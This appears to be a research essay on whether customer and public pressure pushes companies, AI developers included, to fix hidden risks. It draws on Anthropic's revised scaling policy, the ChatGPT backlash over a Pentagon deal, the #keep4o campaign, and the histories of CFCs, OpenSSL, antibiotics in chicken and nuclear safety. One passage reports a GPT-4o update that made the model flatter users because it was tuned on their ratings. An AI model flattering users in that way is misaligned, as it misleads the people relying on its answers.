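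A hidden AI risk would usually not prompt a boycott at all, because nobody outside the company would know about it. The boycotts in King's data were mostly about issues people already had opinions on. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23%, followed by racial discrimination at 13%, the environment at 11% and labour disputes at 10%. Problems with consumer products accounted for 9%.

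The factors that attracted further coverage had little to do with danger. Boycotts led by large organisations got more than ten times as many follow-up articles as those led by informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled the number. Boycotts of companies near the top of Fortune magazine's list of the most admired got 4.4 times as many as boycotts of unranked ones. Leading AI companies are famous enough for boycotts of them to attract this extra coverage, but the people who worry about whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored have no organisation with a million members to call one.

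Still, boycotts have occasionally changed a hidden quality of a product, such as whether tuna is dolphin-friendly. In the late 1980s an activist filmed dolphins dying in tuna boats' nets, and the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called a boycott of Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) reports that the institute's director expected Heinz to hate being known for slaughtering dolphins when it wanted to look healthy and caring. He did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce its revenue. In 1990 Heinz announced that it would stop buying tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. An AI employee who leaked proof of weak security might set off a similar reaction, although a list of file permissions would be much less gripping than the dolphin film.

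### More press releases about good works

McDonnell and King also examined what companies did to repair their image. They took 221 cases from 195 boycotts over the same period and matched each target with an untargeted company of similar size and reputation. They then counted press releases about good works such as disaster relief, environmental programmes and support for schools.

The boycotted companies issued an average of 2.42 press releases about their good works in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. The average for the comparison companies fell slightly, from 2.61 to about 2.4, so a general trend toward such releases cannot explain the rise. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with about 12% more of these claims.

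None of the releases mentioned the boycott. The later releases were no more likely to announce a donation, and the sums were not significantly larger, so the companies did not seem to become more generous. They mostly said more of what they had said before. McDonnell and King read this as an attempt to dilute bad publicity without giving the accusers any credit.

After a scandal, a company can be expected to make more announcements about its responsible conduct whether or not it has fixed anything, especially when coverage is heaviest. Counting an AI company's safety announcements would therefore make public anger look effective nearly every time. A better sign of real repair would be a change that addresses the original accusation and that an outsider can confirm.

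The researchers counted companies' claims rather than measuring their conduct, so the study doesn't show that companies improve their image instead of repairing the problem. A company can do both. McDonnell and King also see some good in these claims, arguing that a company that keeps presenting itself as responsible can gradually change its character. They name Walmart and Nike as companies that became practised at presenting themselves this way because so many activists targeted them. An AI company that repeatedly advertises its safety work may hire people who believe the advertisements and then hold the company to them.

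### A weaker promise at Anthropic

Two events in the last week of February 2026 are unusually comparable. In one, an AI company changed how it said it would handle catastrophic risks. The other involved a military contract, and customers reacted to it within a day.

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks that many AI companies now have. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a dangerous model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that language.

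Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, that the new policy also weakened the company's plans for securing model weights. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections. But security strong enough to stop theft by governments, which the old policy reserved for more capable models, now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

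Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and giving its reasons for going ahead. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

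The harshest reading is that Anthropic dropped the promise as it became expensive to keep. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls it part of a trend in which leading companies weaken their commitments as profits grow. It warns of a vicious circle in which each loosened commitment speeds up development, which gives rivals a reason to loosen theirs. The new mechanisms also rely heavily on trust in the company. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact from its reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

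Williams and Freund nonetheless ended up more favourable than they began. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without similar ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise it would not keep. The Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

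The change has mixed effects on public pressure. Risk Reports make it easier for a specialist to detect a problem. But breaking a promise to pause, unlike publishing a report, would have been news, and reporters who could not assess a model's safeguards could still have written that Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund similarly predict that an admission of unacceptable risk in a report, alongside a justification for releasing the model, would provoke less public reaction than a broken commitment.

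### The Pentagon dispute

While revising its policy, Anthropic was also arguing with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the Center for AI Safety, the department wanted to be free to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump said the government would cancel the company's contract. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for foreign adversaries. The department applied the label on 5 March, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

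OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Leaving one company is a smaller sacrifice than giving up generative AI altogether, which a call in September 2026 would ask people to do.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, of the reaction to the deal.

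| United States, Saturday 28 February 2026 | Change from the day before |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app | +295% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store | +775% |
| Downloads of ChatGPT | −13% |
| Daily users of ChatGPT | −13% |
| Downloads of Claude | +51% |
| Daily users of Claude | +5% |

Claude's downloads had already risen by 37% on the Friday, so they roughly doubled in two days. Claude topped Apple's American download chart that Saturday, and on 2 March its daily American downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

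### What the 295% measures

A rise of 295% means almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Lee does not say how many that was. If one user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month. On the same assumption, ChatGPT lost an extra eight users in every 1,000 over those four days.

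Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription or close an account, and people who delete it can keep using the website or reinstall the app a week later.

Other figures suggest a real but much smaller loss. Daily use fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people use ChatGPT for work and would have used it less at the weekend anyway. Compared with the previous week, American use of the app was down by about 2%. Visits to the website fell further, and were 17% lower on the Sunday than a week earlier. Worldwide, the number of people using the app rose by 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's audience on phones was still about 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude could grow very quickly by attracting a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

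OpenAI soon amended the agreement and said the new version barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance. That would probably count as a concession under King's definition. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to public anger, although it also had to consider its staff and members of Congress. The Center for AI Safety reports that sceptics found the wording vague enough to allow the surveillance it was supposed to prohibit. Customers cannot tell whether the amendment fixed the problem, because they cannot watch what the military does with a model.

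The evidence on lasting losses is thin. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow 43,296 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude. About a quarter of those who had paid for both had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT.

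The gap cannot be attributed to the Pentagon deal, because people who already paid for both services could compare them every day, and new versions of both came out during those months. Even if the deal caused the entire gap, that would be about 190 people, or 0.4% of the subscribers in the study. Many more of those who paid only for ChatGPT left, and some of them may have left in protest too, but YipitData gives no figure from an ordinary six months for comparison. The data rule out little beyond a mass departure of paying customers.

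### Unaware or unconcerned

Anthropic weakened a safety commitment on a Tuesday, and by the weekend it was gaining customers at record speed. More than a million people a day were signing up around that time, according to the Center for AI Safety. This growth does not necessarily mean that customers do not care about catastrophic risk.

Download figures can't support that conclusion. Most of the people who installed Claude that weekend had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so their installs don't show indifference to the change. Those who had heard about it may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons, as Williams and Freund largely did. Download figures also leave out anyone whom the policy change put off.

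A worried customer also had no better company to switch to. The Center for AI Safety judged that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models either. By contrast, a customer who disliked the Pentagon deal could switch to a company that had publicly refused one, and Claude had recently added a feature for importing saved memories from another service. Since customers could not get a binding promise to pause by changing apps, researchers have to offer them one to find out whether they would reward it, as experiments on what customers will pay can do.

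The comparison is stronger evidence about which issues public pressure targets. Two stories about AI companies appeared in the same week, and customers reacted to the one involving a president, a war department and an easily understood refusal. The other story, a weaker promise on model-weight security, was closer to a hidden risk, but the company that made the promise still had a record week. An executive could not tell from those sales figures whether customers were unaware of the weaker promise or unconcerned by it, and would have little commercial reason to find out.

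### When customers oppose a safety measure

Customers may not push hard enough for safety, and they can also push against it. The history of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, includes examples of both.

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. People posted absurd examples online, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. The fault was technical, but anyone could demonstrate it with a screenshot. OpenAI later explained that the update had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. Users' approval had therefore helped to cause the fault. People like flattery in a single answer and may object only when they see that everyone is getting it.

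On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Thousands of people protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protest was much more successful than the average boycott.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers coded every post by hand and agreed closely. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui who could not exist without GPT-4o, and others credited the model with helping them through depression. Demands for rights appeared in about half of the posts that used words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or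 no such language. The first group had only 31 posts, though, and the whole sample came from 381 accounts.

Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining to change things). The people who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 chose exit because Claude was a reasonable substitute. GPT-4o's admirers thought nothing could replace it, so they stayed and complained.

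OpenAI described GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In September 2025 the company also confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a different model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI considered these changes safety measures, but some users saw them as interference with a companion or a paid service.

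*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the best indication of how common such objections were. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026, and categorized them using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model under dispute. Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 42% were for continued access to GPT-4o and 21% were against interventions in how the model behaved.

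That 21% is an upper limit on opposition to safety measures, and the true share is probably well below it. The category combines safety mechanisms with routing between models, system settings and other restrictions, so it includes people who were only annoyed at getting worse answers. In 39% of these posts the writer also argued that there was no equivalent alternative, and in 30% the writer praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its responses. Opposition to interventions appears in 10% of all the posts clear enough to classify. Wu has so far tested the reliability of the coding for users' reasons, using 200 posts, but not of the coding for their demands. People who post under #keep4o are also not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users.

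Still, part of the disagreement was real. Users' most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust and a continuing relationship with it, cited in 37% of the posts that gave any reason. That is close to what OpenAI had called a danger. The users may have been right about their own lives, since a model that comforts one lonely person can harm another, and OpenAI could have handled the first removal with more notice and tact. But simply doing what these customers asked would also have preserved the emotional reliance.

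Some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with these customers. Wu quotes one employee, who posts as roon, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon. The employee later deleted the post. It did not help OpenAI's relations with its customers, but it shows that the company faced opposing pressure from people with inside knowledge and people with strong feelings.

The second campaign drew more posts than the first but failed. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and posting peaked around 13 February, when it retired the model. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. A small group can post a lot without threatening much revenue, and this time the company could afford to refuse.

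An AI company might be less willing to refuse customers' demands if a safety measure inconvenienced all of them, for example by holding back some of a model's abilities to keep its reasoning easier to monitor. Customers could object by switching to a rival, without a public campaign, and few of them would think of this as opposing safety.

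## Case histories of other hidden technical hazards

The evidence about AI customers covers only a few years, which is too short to show whether a fix lasts once the anger that prompted it fades. Four other hazards have longer histories: damage to the ozone layer, underfunded security software, antibiotics in chicken and poorly run nuclear plants. In each case, the danger was visible to a few specialists but not to the people paying for the product.

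### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. People using spray cans could not have noticed this, and even scientists could not yet detect any damage. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, written soon after autumn 1976, explains that the estimated ozone loss so far was 0.5%, too small to distinguish from natural fluctuations of up to 5% in either direction.

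Molina and Rowland took their findings beyond the journals to the public. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recount that the two held a press conference with the help of an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. They warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays. Manufacturers responded with full-page advertisements questioning the science. The subject also came up in a television comedy, in which a man told his wife that her hair spray was a killer.

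On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, announced that it had taken CFCs out of its production lines. The company's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says it bought newspaper advertisements and planned new labels telling customers to "use with confidence". Mennen and Gillette also switched.

The federal ban on making CFCs for most sprays began in October 1978, after emissions from aerosols had already fallen substantially. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that aerosols released 511 million pounds of these gases in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of around 40%. The Food and Drug Administration's *Fluorocarbons EIS*, an environmental impact statement from February 1978, lists public concern and an industry advertising campaign for other kinds of dispenser as the likely causes.

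Public concern probably does not explain the whole drop. Federal agencies announced in October 1976 that they intended to phase out CFC sprays, so some companies may have switched in 1977 because they expected a ban. The recession of 1974 and 1975 may also have contributed. According to figures published by UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, world production of CFC-11, one of the two main gases, fell by 15% in 1975 but rose by 8% in 1976. The 40% figure also measures gas rather than cans, so it combines the effect of shoppers giving up sprays with that of companies switching to a different gas.

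Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban, but that is hard to reconcile with the 300 million pounds still going into the air in 1977. Public pressure seems to have caused a large part of the switch, and the law caused most of the rest.

Even so, this is the best example of customers acting on a danger that nobody could see or even measure. It helped that hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants accounted for three-quarters of the propellant released, and that anyone could buy a roll-on or a pump instead. A chemist could check whether a company's label was true. Changing the gas was also cheap, since propane and isobutane cost less than CFCs, and SC Johnson says the change saved it millions of dollars.

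### The same gases in refrigerators and foam

CFCs also cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, and manufacturers used them to expand plastic foam and clean electronic parts. Most sofa buyers did not know that the cushions had anything to do with the ozone layer. The table adds together the figures in UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), which cover producers in much of the world.

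| Use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 1976, thousand tonnes | 1986, thousand tonnes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | 432 | 224 | −48% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 224 | +45% |
| Foam | 112 | 253 | +126% |
| Other uses | 52 | 47 | −9% |
| Total | 751 | 749 | 0% |

Total CFC sales fell by a fifth between 1976 and 1982, but growth in the less visible uses then reversed the entire decline. The rebound was even stronger in the United States. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) reports that by 1985 the country was using more CFCs than before 1974.

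The campaign against sprays was still worthwhile. If aerosol sales had stayed at their 1976 level and everything else had grown as it did, the 1986 total would have been 28% higher. There is also no sign that giving up CFC sprays caused the growth in refrigerators and foam, which people wanted anyway. But the public had reacted to only one of the uses of CFCs that affected the ozone layer.

The government had meant to regulate the other uses of CFCs too. In April 1980 the EPA's deputy administrator announced a plan to hold American production at its 1979 level (Blum, 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). DuPont, the largest producer, helped to set up a lobbying group to resist further rules, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) suggests the company hardly needed the group, because the public and the press had lost interest once sprays were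 regulated. A history published by NASA (2023) adds that the Reagan administration put the EPA's proposals on hold and that environmental groups were "resting on their laurels". DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which could not compete on price while CFCs remained legal.

Some of this loss of interest between 1976 and 1983 was a reasonable response to the evidence. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, well below earlier figures.

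In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. NASA's satellites had recorded it too, but its researchers had assumed the strange readings were errors. NASA then produced colour images of a hole the size of the continental United States, which television news showed repeatedly. Public pressure spread to less visible uses of CFCs. Schoolchildren confronted McDonald's about its foam packaging, and in 1987 campaigners used EPA emissions data to name the biggest industrial emitters.

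DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in September 1986, after its own scientists had calculated that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. Maxwell and Briscoe also stress the commercial appeal of limits: the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, but only if governments restricted CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out, and by 2000 sales of the two main gases were 96% below their 1987 level.

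Ozone research and reporting continued through the quiet years between the spray ban and the discovery of the hole. A law passed in the 1970s required NASA to report to policymakers on the state of ozone science every two years, and the agency had a steady research budget of $20 million to $30 million a year. Its programme manager, Robert Watson, used the reports to get 150 scientists from 11 countries to agree on the facts. Governments signed a framework treaty, with no limits in it, two months before the British paper appeared. When the public became alarmed again, the experts, measurements and negotiations for a response were already in place. CFC use had kept growing despite the routine reports, though, and it took a picture of the hole to stop that growth.

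The AI equivalent of the refrigerator is a model used inside the company that built it. Customers might persuade the company to make its public chatbot safer while the company runs the same model, or a stronger one, internally with fewer safeguards.

### Security software that nobody paid for

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that could expose passwords and other private data. Hundreds of thousands of websites, including some of the largest, had been running the flawed code for two years, and their users had no way to notice.

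OpenSSL's developers knew about the conditions that made such a flaw likely, though not about the flaw itself. Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* puts donations to the project at about $2,000 a year. Krawczyk reported at the time that most of the project's money came from support contracts, that its total income had never passed $1 million a year, and that it had one full-time worker. Any of the companies relying on OpenSSL could have found this out by asking. None had much reason to pay for better security, because its competitors would have benefited too.

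A Finnish security firm gave the flaw a name, Heartbleed, and a logo of a dripping red heart, which made it much easier for the press to cover. Developers released a corrected version on the day of the announcement, and large websites installed it quickly. OpenSSL's shortage of staff took longer to fix. The first donations, mostly from individuals, came to about $9,000, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. Steve Marquess, the president of OpenSSL's foundation, wanted enough money for half a dozen full-time staff.

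The large companies responded within weeks. Ars Technica reported that thirteen of them, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon's cloud business, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. That came to $3.9 million, to be shared among many projects. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation and organised the fund, said, "We should have done this three years ago". Five more backers had joined by the end of May.

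OpenSSL got two full-time developers for three years and a security audit. Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, written a year after the fund began, mentions that the money also paid for the team's first meeting in 15 years. This was an improvement, but two developers were well short of the six people Marquess had asked for. OpenSSL (2023) wrote that it had always known the funding was a short-term measure, and that its later experiments with other sources had not produced a reliable income.

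Concern about the security of free software later spread beyond OpenSSL. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that keeps records of what a program does. Volunteers maintained it, and a vast number of business systems used it, many without their owners' knowledge. The White House called technology companies to a meeting the next month. In May 2022 the industry announced a plan to spend about $150 million over two years on the security of free software, with $30 million pledged at the start.

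In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated a delay of about half a second on his computer and found a backdoor hidden in xz, a free file-compression program. One unpaid volunteer had maintained xz for years. When users complained in 2022 that he was slow, he told them that he had mental health problems and that xz was a hobby. A newcomer offered to help, did useful work for two years, gained control of new releases and then added the backdoor. Freund caught it before it reached most of the computers that would have received it.

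So the lesson spread, but mostly to projects that people had already heard of. A year after the fund began, the Linux Foundation warned in a post that a couple of people largely maintained the software that synchronizes the world's computer clocks. Knowing that this kind of problem existed did not help anyone predict that xz would be next. But nobody can count the flaws that funded developers found and fixed in the meantime, so the record of disasters makes the funding look less useful than it was.

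### Antibiotics in chicken

Chicken producers used to give antibiotics to whole flocks to prevent disease and make the birds grow faster. This encourages bacteria that resist antibiotics, including ones doctors rely on. Shoppers cannot taste antibiotics in a chicken, and a patient with a resistant infection can rarely trace it to a farm. A British government committee warned about the danger in 1969, and in 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed restrictions on two common types of antibiotic in animal feed but never finalized them.

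Campaigners made the issue visible by targeting restaurants. In 2015 a group of consumer, health and environmental organisations began grading the 25 largest American chains on their antibiotic policies every year. Five chains passed in the first year and 14 in 2017. KFC rose from a failing grade to a B− after promising to stop serving chicken raised with antibiotics important to human medicine.

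The scorecard did not prompt every promise it recorded. CNN's *Chick-fil-A will stop using its ‘no antibiotics ever’ label on chicken* dates Chick-fil-A's pledge to 2014, before the first grades. Tyson, America's largest poultry company, made its commitment in 2015. Each promise also made the next one easier, since a restaurant can only buy chicken that meets its pledge if somebody produces it.

Sales of medically important antibiotics for chickens did fall, by 47% between 2016 and 2017, according to the Food and Drug Administration. But in January 2017, new federal rules ended the use of these drugs to speed up growth and required a vet's approval for other uses in feed and water. Sales for cattle and pigs, which were subject to the same rules but fewer pledges, fell by 35%. The larger fall for chickens is roughly what one would expect if the pledges had an effect beyond that of the law,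 although the animals also differ in other ways.

A few companies control nearly everything about how a chicken is raised. According to slides from the National Academies, farmers work under contract to a single company and must follow its health programme. One decision at Tyson could therefore change the treatment of millions of birds. This made chickens a good target for a campaign, but they were a small part of the problem. In 2017 they accounted for about 5% of sales of medically important antibiotics for American farm animals, compared with 42% for cattle and 36% for pigs.

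Companies then weakened the strictest promises. In July 2023 Tyson began replacing its "no antibiotics ever" label with "no antibiotics important to human medicine". The company said it was following "current science" (CIDRAP News, *Tyson to drop 'No Antibiotics Ever' label from some chicken products*). Chick-fil-A announced the same change in March 2024 and told Fortune (2024) that it was worried about getting enough antibiotic-free chicken. Panera Bread also loosened its standards, according to Salon's *Chick-fil-A is ditching its “no antibiotics ever” label* (2024).

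The companies dropped part of their pledge but kept the part that mattered most. The drugs Tyson wanted to use again were mainly ionophores, which control a gut parasite in chickens and which doctors do not give to people, so the original slogan had promised more than the main danger required. ProFood World's *Why Chick-fil-A Is Abandoning Its No Antibiotics Ever Promise* notes that the owner of Burger King had chosen the looser standard from the start, in 2017. But researchers are still studying whether ionophores can indirectly encourage resistance to human drugs. Perdue, another large producer, has kept the stricter pledge, and a critic quoted in Environmental Health News' *Big chicken producers roll back on antibiotic-free promises* takes this as proof that Tyson could have done so.

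Customers had little chance of judging this argument, because they could see that the word "ever" had disappeared but not whether the chicken had become any more dangerous. Anthropic's revised safety policy put its customers in much the same position. A label's reliability also depends on the testing behind it. In 2024, the US Department of Agriculture reported finding antibiotic residues in about 20% of its samples from cattle bound for the "raised without antibiotics" market.

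### Three Mile Island and the inspectors from other plants

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the reactor was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, then urged his company to give operators new instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

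On 28 March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and about half of the core melted. More than 100,000 people left the area. The accident caused no detectable radiation injuries, and Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains in *TMI Lessons* that the official inquiries nevertheless treated such accidents as intolerable. Public alarm was certainly out of proportion to the measured harm, but less clearly out of proportion to the danger, because the accident exposed an industry in which the lessons of a near miss at one plant did not reach the others.

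One of those inquiries wrote in 1980 that intense media attention "may be the best insurance" against a repeat. The plants' owners did not rely on that attention, and in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every company running an American nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. They spend about two weeks watching how people work, then help to grade the plant. INPO also collects reports of near misses and sends the lessons to all the companies, which had not happened after Davis-Besse.

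INPO's head presents its grades to the chief executives of all the companies at a private annual meeting, where the worst performers have to sit among their peers. The grades are not published. Rees's *Hostages of each other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe the "appalling state" of safety practice before the accident and INPO's part in changing it. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer during the 1980s.

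Public attention moved on, but the companies' reasons for supporting INPO did not depend on it. Each believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. They could also be frank with one another, since most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers. Because they had acted while alarm was still high, INPO had staff, premises and regular dues before interest faded.

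Peer pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, but the company was able to ignore it until the federal regulator, which had legal power, acted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter about the company's leadership, and its top executives soon left.

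Accounts differ on how much credit the industry and the NRC each deserve. Rees's publisher calls the story a "surprising success of self-regulation", while *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* emphasises the NRC's reforms between 1979 and 1985. Self-regulation and federal reform are hard to separate because the companies supported INPO partly to keep the regulator at a distance, a motive that would have been much weaker without a regulator to fear. A utility executive quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* said that the NRC "should not try to manage our business".

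Insurance gave the companies another reason to take part. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the owner's property insurance paid only $300 million. The companies then created a mutual insurer that required its members to belong to INPO. It considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade cost a company money even when no newspaper knew about it. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers.

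The system has had serious lapses. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the pressure. The damage had grown for years, during which both INPO and the NRC visited the plant, and the NRC had recently let the company postpone an inspection.

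Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI companies are few and worry about their shared reputation. But they compete fiercely with one another, so showing a rival's engineers how they guard their model weights would put them at a disadvantage. They also have no regulator that can close a badly run laboratory, as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, and no insurer whose coverage they need.

### How the cases compare

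| | Was pressure aimed at the risk? | Did it match the risk's size? | Did it last? | Did it produce a real repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs before the ozone hole | Only at sprays | Partly; concern fell with scientists' estimates but ignored growing uses | About four years | For sprays, with help from a ban; total sales recovered |
| OpenSSL | Yes, but only after the flaw was public | No; money followed publicity | Funding lasted three years | The flaw was fixed; staffing improved for a time |
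| Antibiotics in chicken | Yes, though the slogan was broader than the main risk | No; cattle and pigs received far more of the drugs | Eight to ten years for the strictest pledges | Yes, with help from federal rules |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, after an accident | It exceeded the measured harm | Decades, through INPO, insurers and the NRC | Yes, with serious lapses |

The cases did worst on the size test. People pressed hardest when they could point to an object, such as a spray can or a bucket of chicken, but the larger part of the problem was often elsewhere. Pressure led to more real repair than a pessimist might expect, although a law or regulator was partly responsible in three of the cases. The exception was OpenSSL, where the funding ran out.

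Public attention also had more varied triggers than theories based on disasters would suggest. Nuclear safety drew attention only after an accident, and OpenSSL only after a dangerous flaw was found, but the campaigns against aerosol sprays and antibiotics had no focusing event. Campaigners and scientists instead connected an invisible process to something people bought every week. This is harder to do for hidden AI risks, because customers who want well-guarded model weights have no substitute to buy, as deodorant users did with roll-ons.

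Four hand-picked cases can show that public pressure is possible, but not how often it works. They are famous because somebody found the hazard and the public eventually heard about it. A danger that experts raised in 1974 and everyone else ignored is much less likely to have a written history. Estimating how often pressure works would require listing the hazards that specialists worried about in some past year and following each one, whether or not it became famous.

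## Surveys and experiments with voters and customers

Case histories mostly cover dangers that people eventually reacted to. To study a danger that has not yet caused an outcry, researchers can ask people about it, or give them a news story or a product and see how they respond. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, and the answers depended heavily on whether the question was about concern (how dangerous people think AI is) or salience (how much AI matters to them compared with other issues).

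### Concern without salience

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

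By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. The comparison is rough because the published figures are rounded, but thinking extinction likely seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

These voters may still care. Someone struggling to pay the rent may put AI third when allowed only two choices. Others may think extinction is a century away, or that no politician can prevent it. Some probably agreed with an alarming statement without thinking about it much.

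The public can worry about technical dangers too. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October poll in which the most common fear was AI hacking secure computer systems. 73% of Americans considered this a high risk, compared with 65% for AI eliminating many jobs and 33% for human extinction. But hacking has familiar consequences, such as stolen money, and people who fear it may never have considered how well AI companies protect their own models.

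Estimates of AI's salience vary widely, partly because pollsters ask different questions. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) gives results from Navigator, a polling project. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

| Source | When | What people chose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
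| Jain | May to June 2026 | Their top two issues | 6% |
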